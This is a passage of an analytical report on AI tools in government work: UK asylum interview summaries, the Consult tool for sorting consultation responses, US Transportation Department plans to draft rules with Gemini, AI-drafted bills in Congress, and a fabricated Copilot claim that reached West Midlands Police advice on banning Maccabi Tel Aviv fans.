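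The middle cost could be that of a wrong refusal that a tribunal later corrects. Appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in early 2025, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, a British immigration law information service. Supporting someone for 50 weeks at an assumed £50 a day costs £17,500, and a hearing might add £2,500. At this cost, caseworkers would have to catch about 94% of the dangerous faults for the tool to break even. But if the tribunal doesn't correct the refusal, the government may send someone back to be tortured or killed, and many people would consider even £200,000 far too low a figure for that harm. A wrong grant causes other harms, such as public spending on someone who doesn't qualify or, rarely, a threat to security. It is also less likely to be discovered, because the recipient has no reason to appeal.

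The time saved also depends on how thoroughly caseworkers check for faults. A caseworker who checks the summary against every page of the transcript will catch the most faults but may save no time. A summary can save time by replacing the transcript, by making it quicker to read, or by reminding caseworkers of an interview they already know. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript, which is a little too strong. The pilot didn't record how much of each transcript people read, so nobody can tell which of these three effects produced the 23-minute saving.

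The best argument for the tool is that caseworkers already make many wrong decisions without it. If 6% of decisions are wrong, that is 60 in every 1,000 cases. Using the 383 hours to prevent one of them would outweigh the 0.9 wrong decisions that the tool adds when caseworkers catch 90% of faults. Faster decisions also help applicants. *Regular procedure*, a guide to the British asylum process, reports a backlog of 64,426 for 2025, more than half of it over six months old.

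However, the Home Office seems more likely to use the time to decide more cases than to decide them more carefully. It raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main asylum offices was meeting its quality target. In Tuckett's survey, 84% of caseworkers thought senior managers put quantity first. High turnover also makes faults in the summaries harder to catch. About 42% of caseworkers leave each year, typically after 11 months in the job, so many of those checking the summaries are beginners.

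The Home Office could use a fairly small study to measure how often caseworkers catch faults in AI summaries. It could take closed cases, plant errors and omissions in the summaries, and ask caseworkers to decide the cases again. If they caught 90% of 200 planted faults, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Detecting an increase in wrong decisions from 6% to 6.5% by comparing live cases would take more than 35,000 cases in each group.

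### What the checks found after the rollout

The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout, monitoring them closely at first, and then evaluating them again on a larger scale. The Home Office decided to expand the tools' use when it published these findings in April 2025. The search tool reached all asylum offices by July 2025. Open Rights Group dates the full rollout of the summaries to April 2026, but the responsible minister told Parliament on 28 April that the summary tool was "not yet fully operational" (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

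Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed the first review. Of the 56 summaries in a second review, 30 failed, or 15% of the 203. If 15% of summaries are faulty rather than 9%, caseworkers in the example above would have to catch about 96% of dangerous faults instead of 94%.

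Open Rights Group concludes that the error rate has risen since the pilot, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. In the pilot, a summary could fail for missing information. Under the Home Office's later standard, which Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. Reviewers also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score on that alone doesn't make it fail. The later figure of 15% may therefore leave out some of the most dangerous summaries, those that read well but omit the fact on which the claim depends.

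Open Rights Group estimates that the checks covered about 0.3% of cases. The true share could be higher, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Caseworkers can report problems to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. That count is a poor measure of the number of faults, because caseworkers can only report the ones they notice.

The search tool now gets even less scrutiny. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. Tuckett had found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied". He also found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Suspending the approved tools might therefore push some caseworkers towards ones that nobody monitors.

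There is no sign yet that the minutes saved on each transcript have led to quicker asylum decisions. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. These figures don't show that the summaries slowed decisions, because the backlog was also shrinking and the number of staff may have changed.

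### Objections and the government's replies

The campaign group Foxglove objected in 2025 that a 9% error rate was far too high for decisions that can be a matter of life and death. In March 2026, Open Rights Group, another campaign group, published a legal opinion it had commissioned, which concluded that the use of the tools was probably unlawful. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the lawyers stressed that both tools create new text for the caseworker to consider, rather than just organising existing documents. They argued that this could make the procedure unfair and lead to decisions based on factual mistakes. They also saw possible breaches of equality and data protection law, since applicants can't correct false statements about themselves in a summary. The opinion is not a court ruling, but applicants could use its arguments to challenge refusals.

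The government's main reply is that trained caseworkers make every decision and can't rely on the tools alone. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, it added that caseworkers must read all the evidence, and that quality reviewers check whether they considered every document. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires caseworkers to check the AI's text against its source. A caseworker could read the transcript, as the rule requires, and still remember the summary's version of the case. The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that human approval is enough protection.

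The Home Office doesn't tell applicants that it has used AI in their case. Norris said that it gives applicants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI hasn't changed this. Under this policy, the Home Office misses a chance to catch errors in the summaries. Applicants know what they said in the interview and can already correct the interview record, so they would be the best people to spot an omission in the summary. Showing them the summary before the decision would take some time, but probably less than an appeal.

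An appeal can correct a wrong refusal, but it does little to improve the tool if nobody connects the error to the summary. Tuckett found that a change of computer system had left the Home Office unable to give asylum offices data on their appeal outcomes, though it expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* argues that hurried decisions merely move costs to the courts and to housing for people awaiting appeals. That is plausible, but nobody can say how much the tools contribute without appeal results for cases with and without summaries. A bill before Parliament also proposes a new appeals authority, which Open Rights Group fears would be less independent than the present tribunal.

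Both tools were still in use in late October 2026. The Home Office had promised to publish updated evaluations but planned no independent audit because it said the tools were still at an early stage. That is a weak reason, since caseworkers across the country already use them on real claims. The borders inspector had asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

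### Consult and the measurement of agreement

British policy teams use another AI tool, Consult, to sort the public's responses to government proposals. The Incubator for AI, which Gilbert used to direct, built it. According to the science ministry, DSIT, Consult first classifies each response by whether it supports the proposal. It then generates a list of topics, merges duplicates and rewrites the topics in neutral language. Officials can correct the topics before Consult assigns them to the responses. The government runs about 500 consultations a year and spends an estimated £20 million on analysing them, according to its page about the tool, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

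French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) evaluated Consult on a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as injections. They compared its labels with those of expert reviewers using the F1 score, which for a single response is

F1 = 2 × labels in common / (Consult's labels + reviewer's labels)

Suppose Consult labels a response "safety", "training" and "cost", while the reviewer chooses "safety", "training" and "enforcement". Each chose three labels and two of them match, so the score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 0.67. A score of 1 means all the labels match. Consult scored 0.76 overall, and its ranking of themes by frequency was nearly identical to the reviewers'.

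The reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 60% of responses. But they could already see the labels, and Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives a median review time of 23 seconds. They may have left some labels unchanged because it was easy to accept a reasonable one. Having reviewers choose labels without seeing Consult's would be a stricter test.

Even then, a disagreement wouldn't always be an error. If someone writes that a clinic let an untrained assistant give injections, one official may reasonably file the response under "safety" and another under "training". An asylum interview transcript is different, because it either records that the police arrested the applicant twice or it doesn't.

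Evaluators therefore also measure how often people agree with one another. In Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to questions about disability benefits and employment support. Consult's labels were closer to the reviewers' labels than the reviewers' labels were to one another. This good result doesn't mean Consult understood the responses better than people did. Suppose seven in ten officials would file the clinic response under "safety" and three in ten under "training". Two officials chosen at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A program that always chose the more popular label, "safety", would agree with a random official 70% of the time.

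Think Digital Partners (2025) reported that, in a review of the water industry with more than 50,000 responses, Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The 83% must come from a different comparison or measure than the 55%, perhaps one in which the analysts had already seen Consult's labels. If both figures were shares of identical labels from the same two teams, Consult could match only one team wherever the two disagreed, so its average agreement with them could be at most 55% plus half of the remaining 45%, or 77.5%.

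Consult sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its work. They had about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. Checking a sample is probably enough for finding the most common themes, because a few wrong labels among thousands hardly affect the ranking. But the most valuable response to a consultation may come from a single engineer who notices that a proposed rule is unworkable. A tool could lose that response among the common themes and still have an excellent F1 score. Officials could test for this by having someone read a random sample in full and list the unusual arguments, then checking whether each one appears in Consult's results.

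## Drafting US transport regulations with a language model

Consult sorts the public's responses to proposals that officials have written, whereas the US Department of Transportation wants a language model to write most of each proposal. The department's rules govern aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals, so a mistake in one can kill people. In January 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed that the department planned to draft rules with its own version of Google's Gemini. ProPublica relied on internal records and interviews with six employees, and the department did not respond to a request for comment.

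### What the records show and what staff remember

According to notes of a January meeting, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. He said this should be possible because getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. The department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, he said. "We want good enough," he told the meeting, and "We're flooding the zone." He also called the department the first agency fully able to draft rules with AI. Two technology officials in the administration doubted that it was leading the way, and one attributed the claim to marketing.

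The share of the work that Gemini would do is less certain, because that figure comes from memory. More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025, and one recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could handle 80 to 90% of writing a regulation. Two recalled him saying that it could produce a proposed rule in minutes or seconds. He asked the audience for a topic, typed some keywords into Gemini and got a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency sets out a new rule or a change to an old one. But one employee remembered that the document seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part that people have to obey.

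The rest of such a notice is mostly the preamble, which explains and justifies the rule. One employee recalled the presenter calling most preamble text "word salad". Three said he showed little concern about hallucinations, which he expected staff to correct.

Some employees feared that errors would lead to lawsuits, injuries and deaths, and that their jobs would be reduced to proofreading. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. He had left before the plan existed, so he was judging the idea rather than the tool. Nobody in the article identified an error in an actual draft. The demonstration, which used only a few keywords, is weak evidence either way about what Gemini could do with the relevant statute, the accident data and a lawyer's instructions.

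### How a federal rule is made

Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, writes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026) that the Administrative Procedure Act requires most agencies to explain a proposed rule, take public comments and justify the final version. The White House also conducts its own review. Different people could catch a drafting error at each stage.

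| Stage | What happens | Who could catch a drafting error |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Staff write the rule and its preamble, and the agency's specialists and lawyers review them | People who know the subject and have the evidence in front of them |
| White House review | The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs examines the more important drafts | Officials who are more likely to question a cost estimate than a citation |
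| Public comment | The agency publishes the proposal, and anyone can respond | Companies, engineers, unions and campaigners, if they notice in time |
| Final rule | The agency answers significant comments, revises the rule and publishes it, often after a second White House review | The staff who answer the comments, although they can also add new errors |
| Court review | Someone affected by the rule may sue, and judges can strike it down | Opposing lawyers and judges, often after the rule has taken effect |

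An agency must go through the same process to change or repeal a rule, according to Hart-Curran and Kranz's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026).

The U.S. Department of Transportation proposed its latest rule about its own rulemaking, *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), on 16 May 2025. The public had a month to respond and sent 18 comments. The department published the final rule on 27 April 2026, just over 11 months later. A 20-minute draft would have shortened only the work before the proposal, unless the department had also used AI to answer the comments.

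The comments did improve the rule. One led the department to promise to publish, or at least summarise, the complaints it relies on when making a rule. But every check missed a small mistake in the final preamble, which places one provision in title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations. That title deals with government personnel, and the department's procedures are in title 49. The mistake is harmless, but AI drafts would go through the same checks.

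The rule also requires an extra round of public comment for regulations that would cost the economy at least $100 million a year, which gives outsiders another chance to find mistakes. Because the threshold is based on costs, a repeal that saves companies money would probably seldom qualify, even if it made transport less safe.

### The duty to give reasons

Courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under the Supreme Court's test, which Ascher quotes, a rule fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, or ignored an important aspect of the problem. It also fails if the agency's explanation contradicts the evidence, or is too implausible to be attributed to a difference of opinion or to expertise.

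Suppose the department wants pipeline operators to inspect a type of valve every two years instead of every year. Gemini drafts a preamble and cites a study as finding no more leaks with the longer interval. If the study actually found more leaks, the explanation contradicts the evidence. If most of these valves fail in winter and the preamble never discusses cold weather, the agency has ignored an important aspect of the problem. If the preamble relies on savings for operators when the statute allows the agency to consider only safety, the agency has considered the wrong factor. All three mistakes can appear in fluent, confident prose, and the last two are hard to find by proofreading because every sentence may be true.

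AI drafting can also pass the test, which concerns the quality of the reasoning, whoever wrote it. Staff could choose the policy themselves, give Gemini the evidence, check each claim in its draft against the source, and ask it what they had overlooked. A preamble written this way might be better than one a tired lawyer wrote alone.

It is less clear whether an agency may choose a policy and have a model supply the reasons. Ascher argues that officials must independently confirm that the reasoning is complete and sound, and that proofreading a model's output doesn't meet their duties. He calls these arguments reasonable but untested. Lawyers have long written justifications for decisions their superiors had already made, but a language model makes the problem worse because it produces such justifications almost instantly and tends to accept the assumptions in its prompt.

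Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, argued in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that advanced AI is a black box, so a court may be unable to tell whether the agency reasoned properly. For drafting, this objection is weaker than it sounds, because judges can't observe an official's thinking either and mainly examine the published reasons and the evidence behind them.

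The objection is more serious when an AI system processes the evidence. The department is using AI agents to sort public comments and detect their sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a Bloomberg report. Former federal officials warned in that report that courts might overturn rules made with AI. An agency must answer significant comments, so if its software buries an important one, as Consult might, the agency may miss a flaw in the rule and also lose in court. The old method was crude too, as the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese told the panel where McFerran spoke, because contractors photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces by hand.

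In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, asked ChatGPT whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and used its answers to cancel more than 1,400 of them. Ascher's *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026) describes the May 2026 ruling that the cancellations were unconstitutional. The court rejected an attempt to blame the software and treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own. The case was about grants rather than regulations, and it concerned free speech and equal treatment rather than the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Even so, an agency that adopts a model's reasons should expect to be held responsible for them.

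### The case for faster drafting

Slow rulemaking can also lead to deaths, because a complex safety rule can take months or years to write. Suppose that a rule would prevent ten deaths a year and that AI drafting would bring it into force three months sooner, saving 2.5 lives. Suppose also that drafting errors raised the chance of a court striking down the rule by ten percentage points, and that starting again would take three years. The expected loss would be 0.1 × 3 × 10, or three lives. With these invented figures, AI drafting is worth using only if it raises the chance of the rule being struck down by less than about eight percentage points. Errors that stayed in the rule and made it less safe would lower that limit.

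"Good enough" may also be a sensible standard for some rules. Removing a requirement to send a form by fax doesn't need months of a senior lawyer's time. The standard is much harder to defend for the valve inspections, and Zerzan didn't distinguish between the two kinds of rule in his recorded remarks.

Even critics of the plan think language models could do a lot of the work. Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) suggests having them review research, present competing views, look for weaknesses in a proposal and draft prose. Ascher compares them to capable junior employees, whose work superiors have always had to check. Other agencies are interested too, including the Treasury, which has reported a tool that finds regulations to repeal and drafts the documents.

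Supporters can add that specialists, the White House, the public and the courts all examine a draft after it is written. This is an advantage over the asylum summaries, which may affect a decision without anyone outside the Home Office seeing them. But these later checks have been getting weaker. Hart-Curran and Kranz report that in the past year the administration has curtailed public participation in rulemaking by using exceptions in the law, asking courts to intervene and working with Congress. Public comment is the check most likely to bring in an engineer who knows the valve.

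Courts are a poor substitute for having a specialist check a draft early. They act only if somebody sues, and they can strike down a whole rule over a fault that the specialist could easily have corrected. Even the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, which favours using AI to find duplicate or unlawful regulations, says a court could reject an error-laden rule over a minor mistake of this kind. So an administration that wants to repeal rules quickly also has a reason to draft carefully.

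### How much can the reviewers read?

The plan relies most on the department's own staff, and there are fewer of them. ProPublica found from federal data that the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, or about 7%, since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. These losses are an argument for the plan, since the remaining staff have more to do, but they are also the main reason to doubt that it will work.

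Suppose an office has 1,000 hours of staff time a month, and each rule normally takes 200 hours to draft and 50 to check. The office can produce four rules a month. If Gemini does the drafting, checking should take longer, because no colleague has read the sources and can vouch for the text.

| | Staff hours to draft | Staff hours to check and correct | Rules per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write the draft | 200 | 50 | 4 |
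| Gemini writes a good draft | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Gemini writes a poor draft | 0 | 300 | 3.3 |

Poor drafts would make the office slower than before. Good drafts would let it more than double its output and still check everything properly, but if its managers wanted 20 rules a month, each rule would get 50 hours of checking, half of what it needs. "Flooding the zone" is therefore a riskier goal than saving time, because it takes time away from checking.

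Ascher similarly argues that an agency should produce no more AI text than its staff can properly review, and shouldn't use a model where checking the answer takes as much effort as working it out. A lawyer can easily check whether a draft describes one court case correctly, but checking that a rule is consistent with every relevant case means doing the research again.

The number of rules is already high. According to the government's *Regulatory Reform Report*, federal agencies completed 646 deregulatory actions in the 2025 fiscal year, and 218 of them deleted or changed parts of the Code of Federal Regulations. These figures cover the whole government, and many of the actions were probably simple, but the White House office that reviews rules, the campaigners who comment on them and the courts have to deal with proposals from every agency.

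### AI-drafted bills in Congress

Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (August 2026) described the strain that AI-drafted bills were putting on the House of Representatives' Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. Congressional staff and outside groups had been sending the office bills written with general tools such as ChatGPT and Claude.

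The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* details the errors. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether money should be a tax credit, a tax deduction, a tax exclusion or a grant. Another person who works with the office gave the example of a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. AI drafts also cite the wrong statutes. Such errors matter most in the binding text, which seemed to be missing from the department's demonstration.

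One person who had advised the office said that its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would spend writing them from scratch. If that is typical, the bills belong in the last row of the table above. But this is one anonymous person's estimate, and nobody has published measurements. The office's workload figures don't settle the matter, because they count requests and don't measure how long each one takes. Requests rose by 72% in the first 60 days of the current Congress compared with the same part of the previous one, but by only 5.7% over the first 13 months. That longer period ended early in 2026, so it is weak evidence about the summer.

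The comparison with the Transportation Department is imperfect because the department's rule writers know their subject, and some have decades of experience, while a congressional aide may know little about tax law. The rule writers would also be correcting drafts they had requested themselves. But their expertise may not last if they stop writing. Congressional staff who use AI to draft bills no longer have to learn the issues as deeply, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*.

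The House office also has a more cautious tool, which shows how a bill would change existing law. When it can't place a change with confidence, it reports an error instead of guessing. A tool for drafting regulations could similarly be limited to citing sources that it can match to documents in the agency's files.

So far, the office's lawyers seem to have stopped the problem from going further. Politico found no entirely AI-written bill among those that either chamber had voted on. This suggests that expert review can work, although it takes up the experts' time. But the office's lawyers have become less experienced, and 58% of them have now served for less than ten years.

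### What has happened since January

As of early December 2026, no published transport rule is publicly known to have been drafted by Gemini. There is also no known court challenge to such a rule or published evaluation of the drafting tool. The only reported example is a Federal Aviation Administration rule that was still unpublished in January. An employee briefed on the matter said the department had drafted it with AI.

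The absence of known cases is weak evidence that the department has dropped the plan, because outsiders have few ways to learn of any. Rodriguez (2025), in *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns*, reported that lawyers were struggling to learn how and when environmental agencies used AI. The U.S. Department of Transportation's published list of its AI uses, *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), covers only October to mid-November 2025, just before the demonstration. The department's strategy for 2026 and 2027, *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, mentions "AI-assisted rulemaking" as a way to give innovators a faster path to market, but doesn't say how much of a rule AI would write.

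The clearest change is a new internal policy on AI, which requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for a final departmental document (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). This makes a person answerable for the text, whereas the presenter's remarks about proofreading had left it vague who was. But the policy doesn't specify how long the review should take or what it must include. It is also unclear when the policy took effect, since the order, dated 26 August, still gives its effective date as "July XX, 2026".

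The same policy requires the department to destroy AI prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must first copy any official records into a separate system, so the rule doesn't necessarily erase important material. But if they don't recognise a conversation with Gemini as a record, it could be lost weeks before even a 30-day draft reached the White House. In the humanities grants case, the exchange with ChatGPT was valuable evidence of why officials had acted. Ascher recommends that reviewers of AI text see the prompts behind it, because a leading question can explain a one-sided answer.

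The department could test the tool without putting any AI-drafted rule into force. It could have staff and Gemini each draft its next 20 routine proposals from the same evidence, then ask lawyers and engineers to review both drafts without knowing which was which. The reviewers would record serious errors, omissions and the hours needed to correct each draft. Old rules would be a less reliable test, because the published versions may be in Gemini's training data. The department could also plant a few false citations and missing safety issues in the drafts, to measure how many its reviewers catch when they have 30 days and many other rules to read.

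## A false AI claim in British police advice on a football match

In October 2025, a false claim from an AI assistant reached a British public body. West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, wanted to keep supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. Its written case cited an earlier match in Britain that never took place. A member of its staff had got this match from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web and write an answer. The staff member apparently had no authorisation to use Copilot, so, unlike the asylum tools, it was used without a pilot or a measured error rate.

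### How the false match reached the safety group

An English council sets safety conditions for a large football ground, with advice from a safety advisory group that includes the police. Within the police, a gold commander sets the strategy for a big event and a silver commander plans the operation.

In a letter to MPs, Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time, traced where the false match came from. On 5 September 2025, the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to look up when Maccabi had last played in the UK. He or she emailed the answer to the silver commander, who noted it in his plan. On 17 September, the intelligence manager repeated it at the operation's first gold meeting.

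Anyone at that meeting could have looked up the match in a public list of results. A football officer had also run a Google search, but Guildford doesn't say in his letter what the officer found or whether anyone compared it with the AI's answer.

The silver commander had another reason to look into the match. Police expecting a foreign club usually consult forces that have already dealt with its fans, and London's police would have been the obvious ones to ask about a visit to West Ham. But the force spoke only to police in the Netherlands, according to the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. A call to London would have exposed the mistake. Perhaps nobody called because the date of an old match looks like a routine detail, and the force's own intelligence manager had supplied it.

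The conversation with the Dutch police on 1 October was about Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, which had led to serious disorder. The force had been planning to admit Maccabi's supporters, but after the conversation it favoured a ban. It briefed the safety group orally on 7 October, and two days later the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale". The gold commander replied on 10 October with a letter containing several false statements about Amsterdam. On 16 October, after another oral briefing, the group advised Aston Villa not to give Maccabi's supporters any tickets.

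After strong public criticism, including from the Prime Minister, the group met again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The silver commander's report for this meeting, written with approval from the most senior level of the force, included the false match. The force's intelligence specialists might have caught the error, but the operation's intelligence commander took no part in preparing the report, and some of its contents had bypassed the intelligence unit. The group upheld the ban, which made little practical difference because Maccabi had already refused any tickets on 20 October, according to Westminster Brief's *West Midlands Police*.

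Members of the safety group could have looked up the match too, but they had not been told that the claim about it came from a chatbot, and they relied on the police to know about risky fixtures. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who oversee the Home Office, concludes that the group should have challenged the police more. The events in Amsterdam were on the public record, and the group had accepted the ban on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards.

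### The denials and the correction

On 1 December, the committee asked Guildford about the match. He said it came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026, he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He learned of the Copilot search on 9 January, and on 12 January he wrote to the committee to correct his evidence and apologise.

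Cooke's findings came out two days later. Guildford had told him, too, that the force hadn't used AI for the report, but another interviewee said the match was "an AI hallucination" from Copilot. The same day, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the House of Commons that she no longer had confidence in the chief constable, as Hansard's *Wednesday 14th January 2026* (2026) records. Guildford retired that week, saying that the "political and media frenzy" around him had become harmful to the force, according to Jacques (2026), in *IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations over decision to ban Maccabi*.

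The committee accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead it. The intelligence manager had used Copilot without authorisation, and at first nobody told Guildford. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and Guildford had had five weeks since the first hearing to find out. The committee called his failure to do so "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He could have asked who first supplied the match and read the email of 5 September, but he relied on others' advice. They may not have known either, or somebody may have been reluctant to admit breaking a rule.

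His explanation would have been weak even if it had been true. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* points out that Google now puts AI-generated overviews among its search results and that Microsoft has built Copilot into its Edge browser. An official can therefore copy a chatbot's answer without choosing to use one. Staff who are asked whether they used AI may then give an honest but wrong answer, so to find out whether a claim came from AI, a senior officer would have to ask which page it came from and open that page.

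### How much of the advice was AI's fault

The match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report of 24 October. The other seven concerned Amsterdam.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham, on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200; the force's own records said about 2,000 |
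| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The force merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans apparently set out to target Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police mentioned one flag; official reports recorded three incidents |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentioned one assault on one driver |
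| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The false claim about the match was probably among the least important of these. As Cooke quotes it, the claim was only that a match took place, which is no reason to ban anybody. The force also had the claim from 5 September, when it was still planning to admit Maccabi's supporters, and changed its mind only after the call with the Dutch police. The claim about the river was more misleading, because it presented a victim as an attacker.

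The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that some of these were in the letter of 10 October, six days before the group's decision. The committee doesn't specify which claims. At least one of the errors seems to have been human. Dutch commanders told Cooke that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when describing a match in Paris, and Guildford told MPs that the figure for Amsterdam was a "professional assumption".

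The safety group based its first decision on oral briefings that Cooke found mostly accurate. But he thinks the errors in the letter and the later report would still have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. IOPC (2026), a statement from the Independent Office for Police Conduct, says the report of 24 October "underpinned the decision", although the group had first decided on the ban eight days earlier.

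Cooke attributes the advice mainly to confirmation bias, meaning that the force gave too much weight to evidence for the ban. Mahmood told the Commons that the force did not speak to police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and more peacefully. It also did not consult Birmingham's Jewish community before recommending the ban. Confirmation bias can also make AI errors harder to catch, because people are less likely to check a claim that supports what they already believe.

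The force also had real reasons for concern. In early September it received intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, and Cooke agreed that the fixture was high-risk. But in its evidence to the safety group, the force emphasised the danger from Maccabi's fans rather than the danger to them. Cooke found no sign that antisemitism, political interference or malice had influenced individual officers. The committee was less sure that politics had played no part, because councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the safety group.

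Correct information about West Ham would therefore probably not have changed the advice, but accurate information about Amsterdam or a call to either Athens or Copenhagen might have. A police force that banned chatbots but changed nothing else could still make most of the same mistakes.

### Who answered for the advice

Guildford had not written the report, but Mahmood told MPs that the final decision on the force's recommendation was his. She blamed him for a failure of leadership, and the AI error was a small part of that failure. Ayoub Khan, the independent MP for Birmingham Perry Barr, which includes Villa Park, called the criticism "nothing but a witch hunt" and said that others were making the chief constable take the blame.

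There is still a good argument for holding the most senior person responsible, because a chief constable can require sources for every claim and send a report back, while the safety group can do little more than ask questions. If responsibility lay only with whoever typed the query, senior officers would have less reason to ask where a claim came from. But the threat of dismissal didn't lead anyone to check this report, and it can't help a leader who doesn't know there is anything to check.

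In August 2026, the IOPC announced that it had notified Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member that it was investigating their conduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. An officer who played a lead role in compiling the report allegedly failed to ensure it was accurate, and Guildford may have failed to scrutinise it properly. The IOPC has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

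A record of sources would have made the checks easier at every stage. If the silver commander's plan had listed "Copilot, 5 September" as the source beside the match, the gold commander, the safety group or Guildford could have seen that nobody had confirmed it. The record should also name the page a member of staff opened to confirm the claim, because chatbots can give false references as well as false facts.

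Good records matter for human sources too. The officer whose meeting with the Dutch police changed the force's mind took notes by hand, turned them into an email eight days later and disposed of the originals. Nobody had recorded the meeting, so Cooke couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch had said. Investigators could, however, trace the false match to a particular search on a particular day.

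A report for the Australian government had a similar fault. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a review, costing about A$440,000, of the system that penalises benefit recipients who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version, published that October, that it had used GPT-4o, and it repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations still stood. Rudge could catch the errors because he knew the field and could look up the references, whereas the safety group had no reference to look up. The Australian government could also recover some money under its contract, although a refund doesn't show whether the advice was sound. Maccabi's supporters and the safety group had no comparable remedy.

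### What changed in 2026

West Midlands Police suspended Copilot, which was still suspended in early March, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Former WMP chief constable investigated for gross misconduct over Maccabi Tel Aviv* (2026). A ban may not prevent a repeat, because the September search was already unauthorised. It could also make staff less willing to admit that a claim came from AI.

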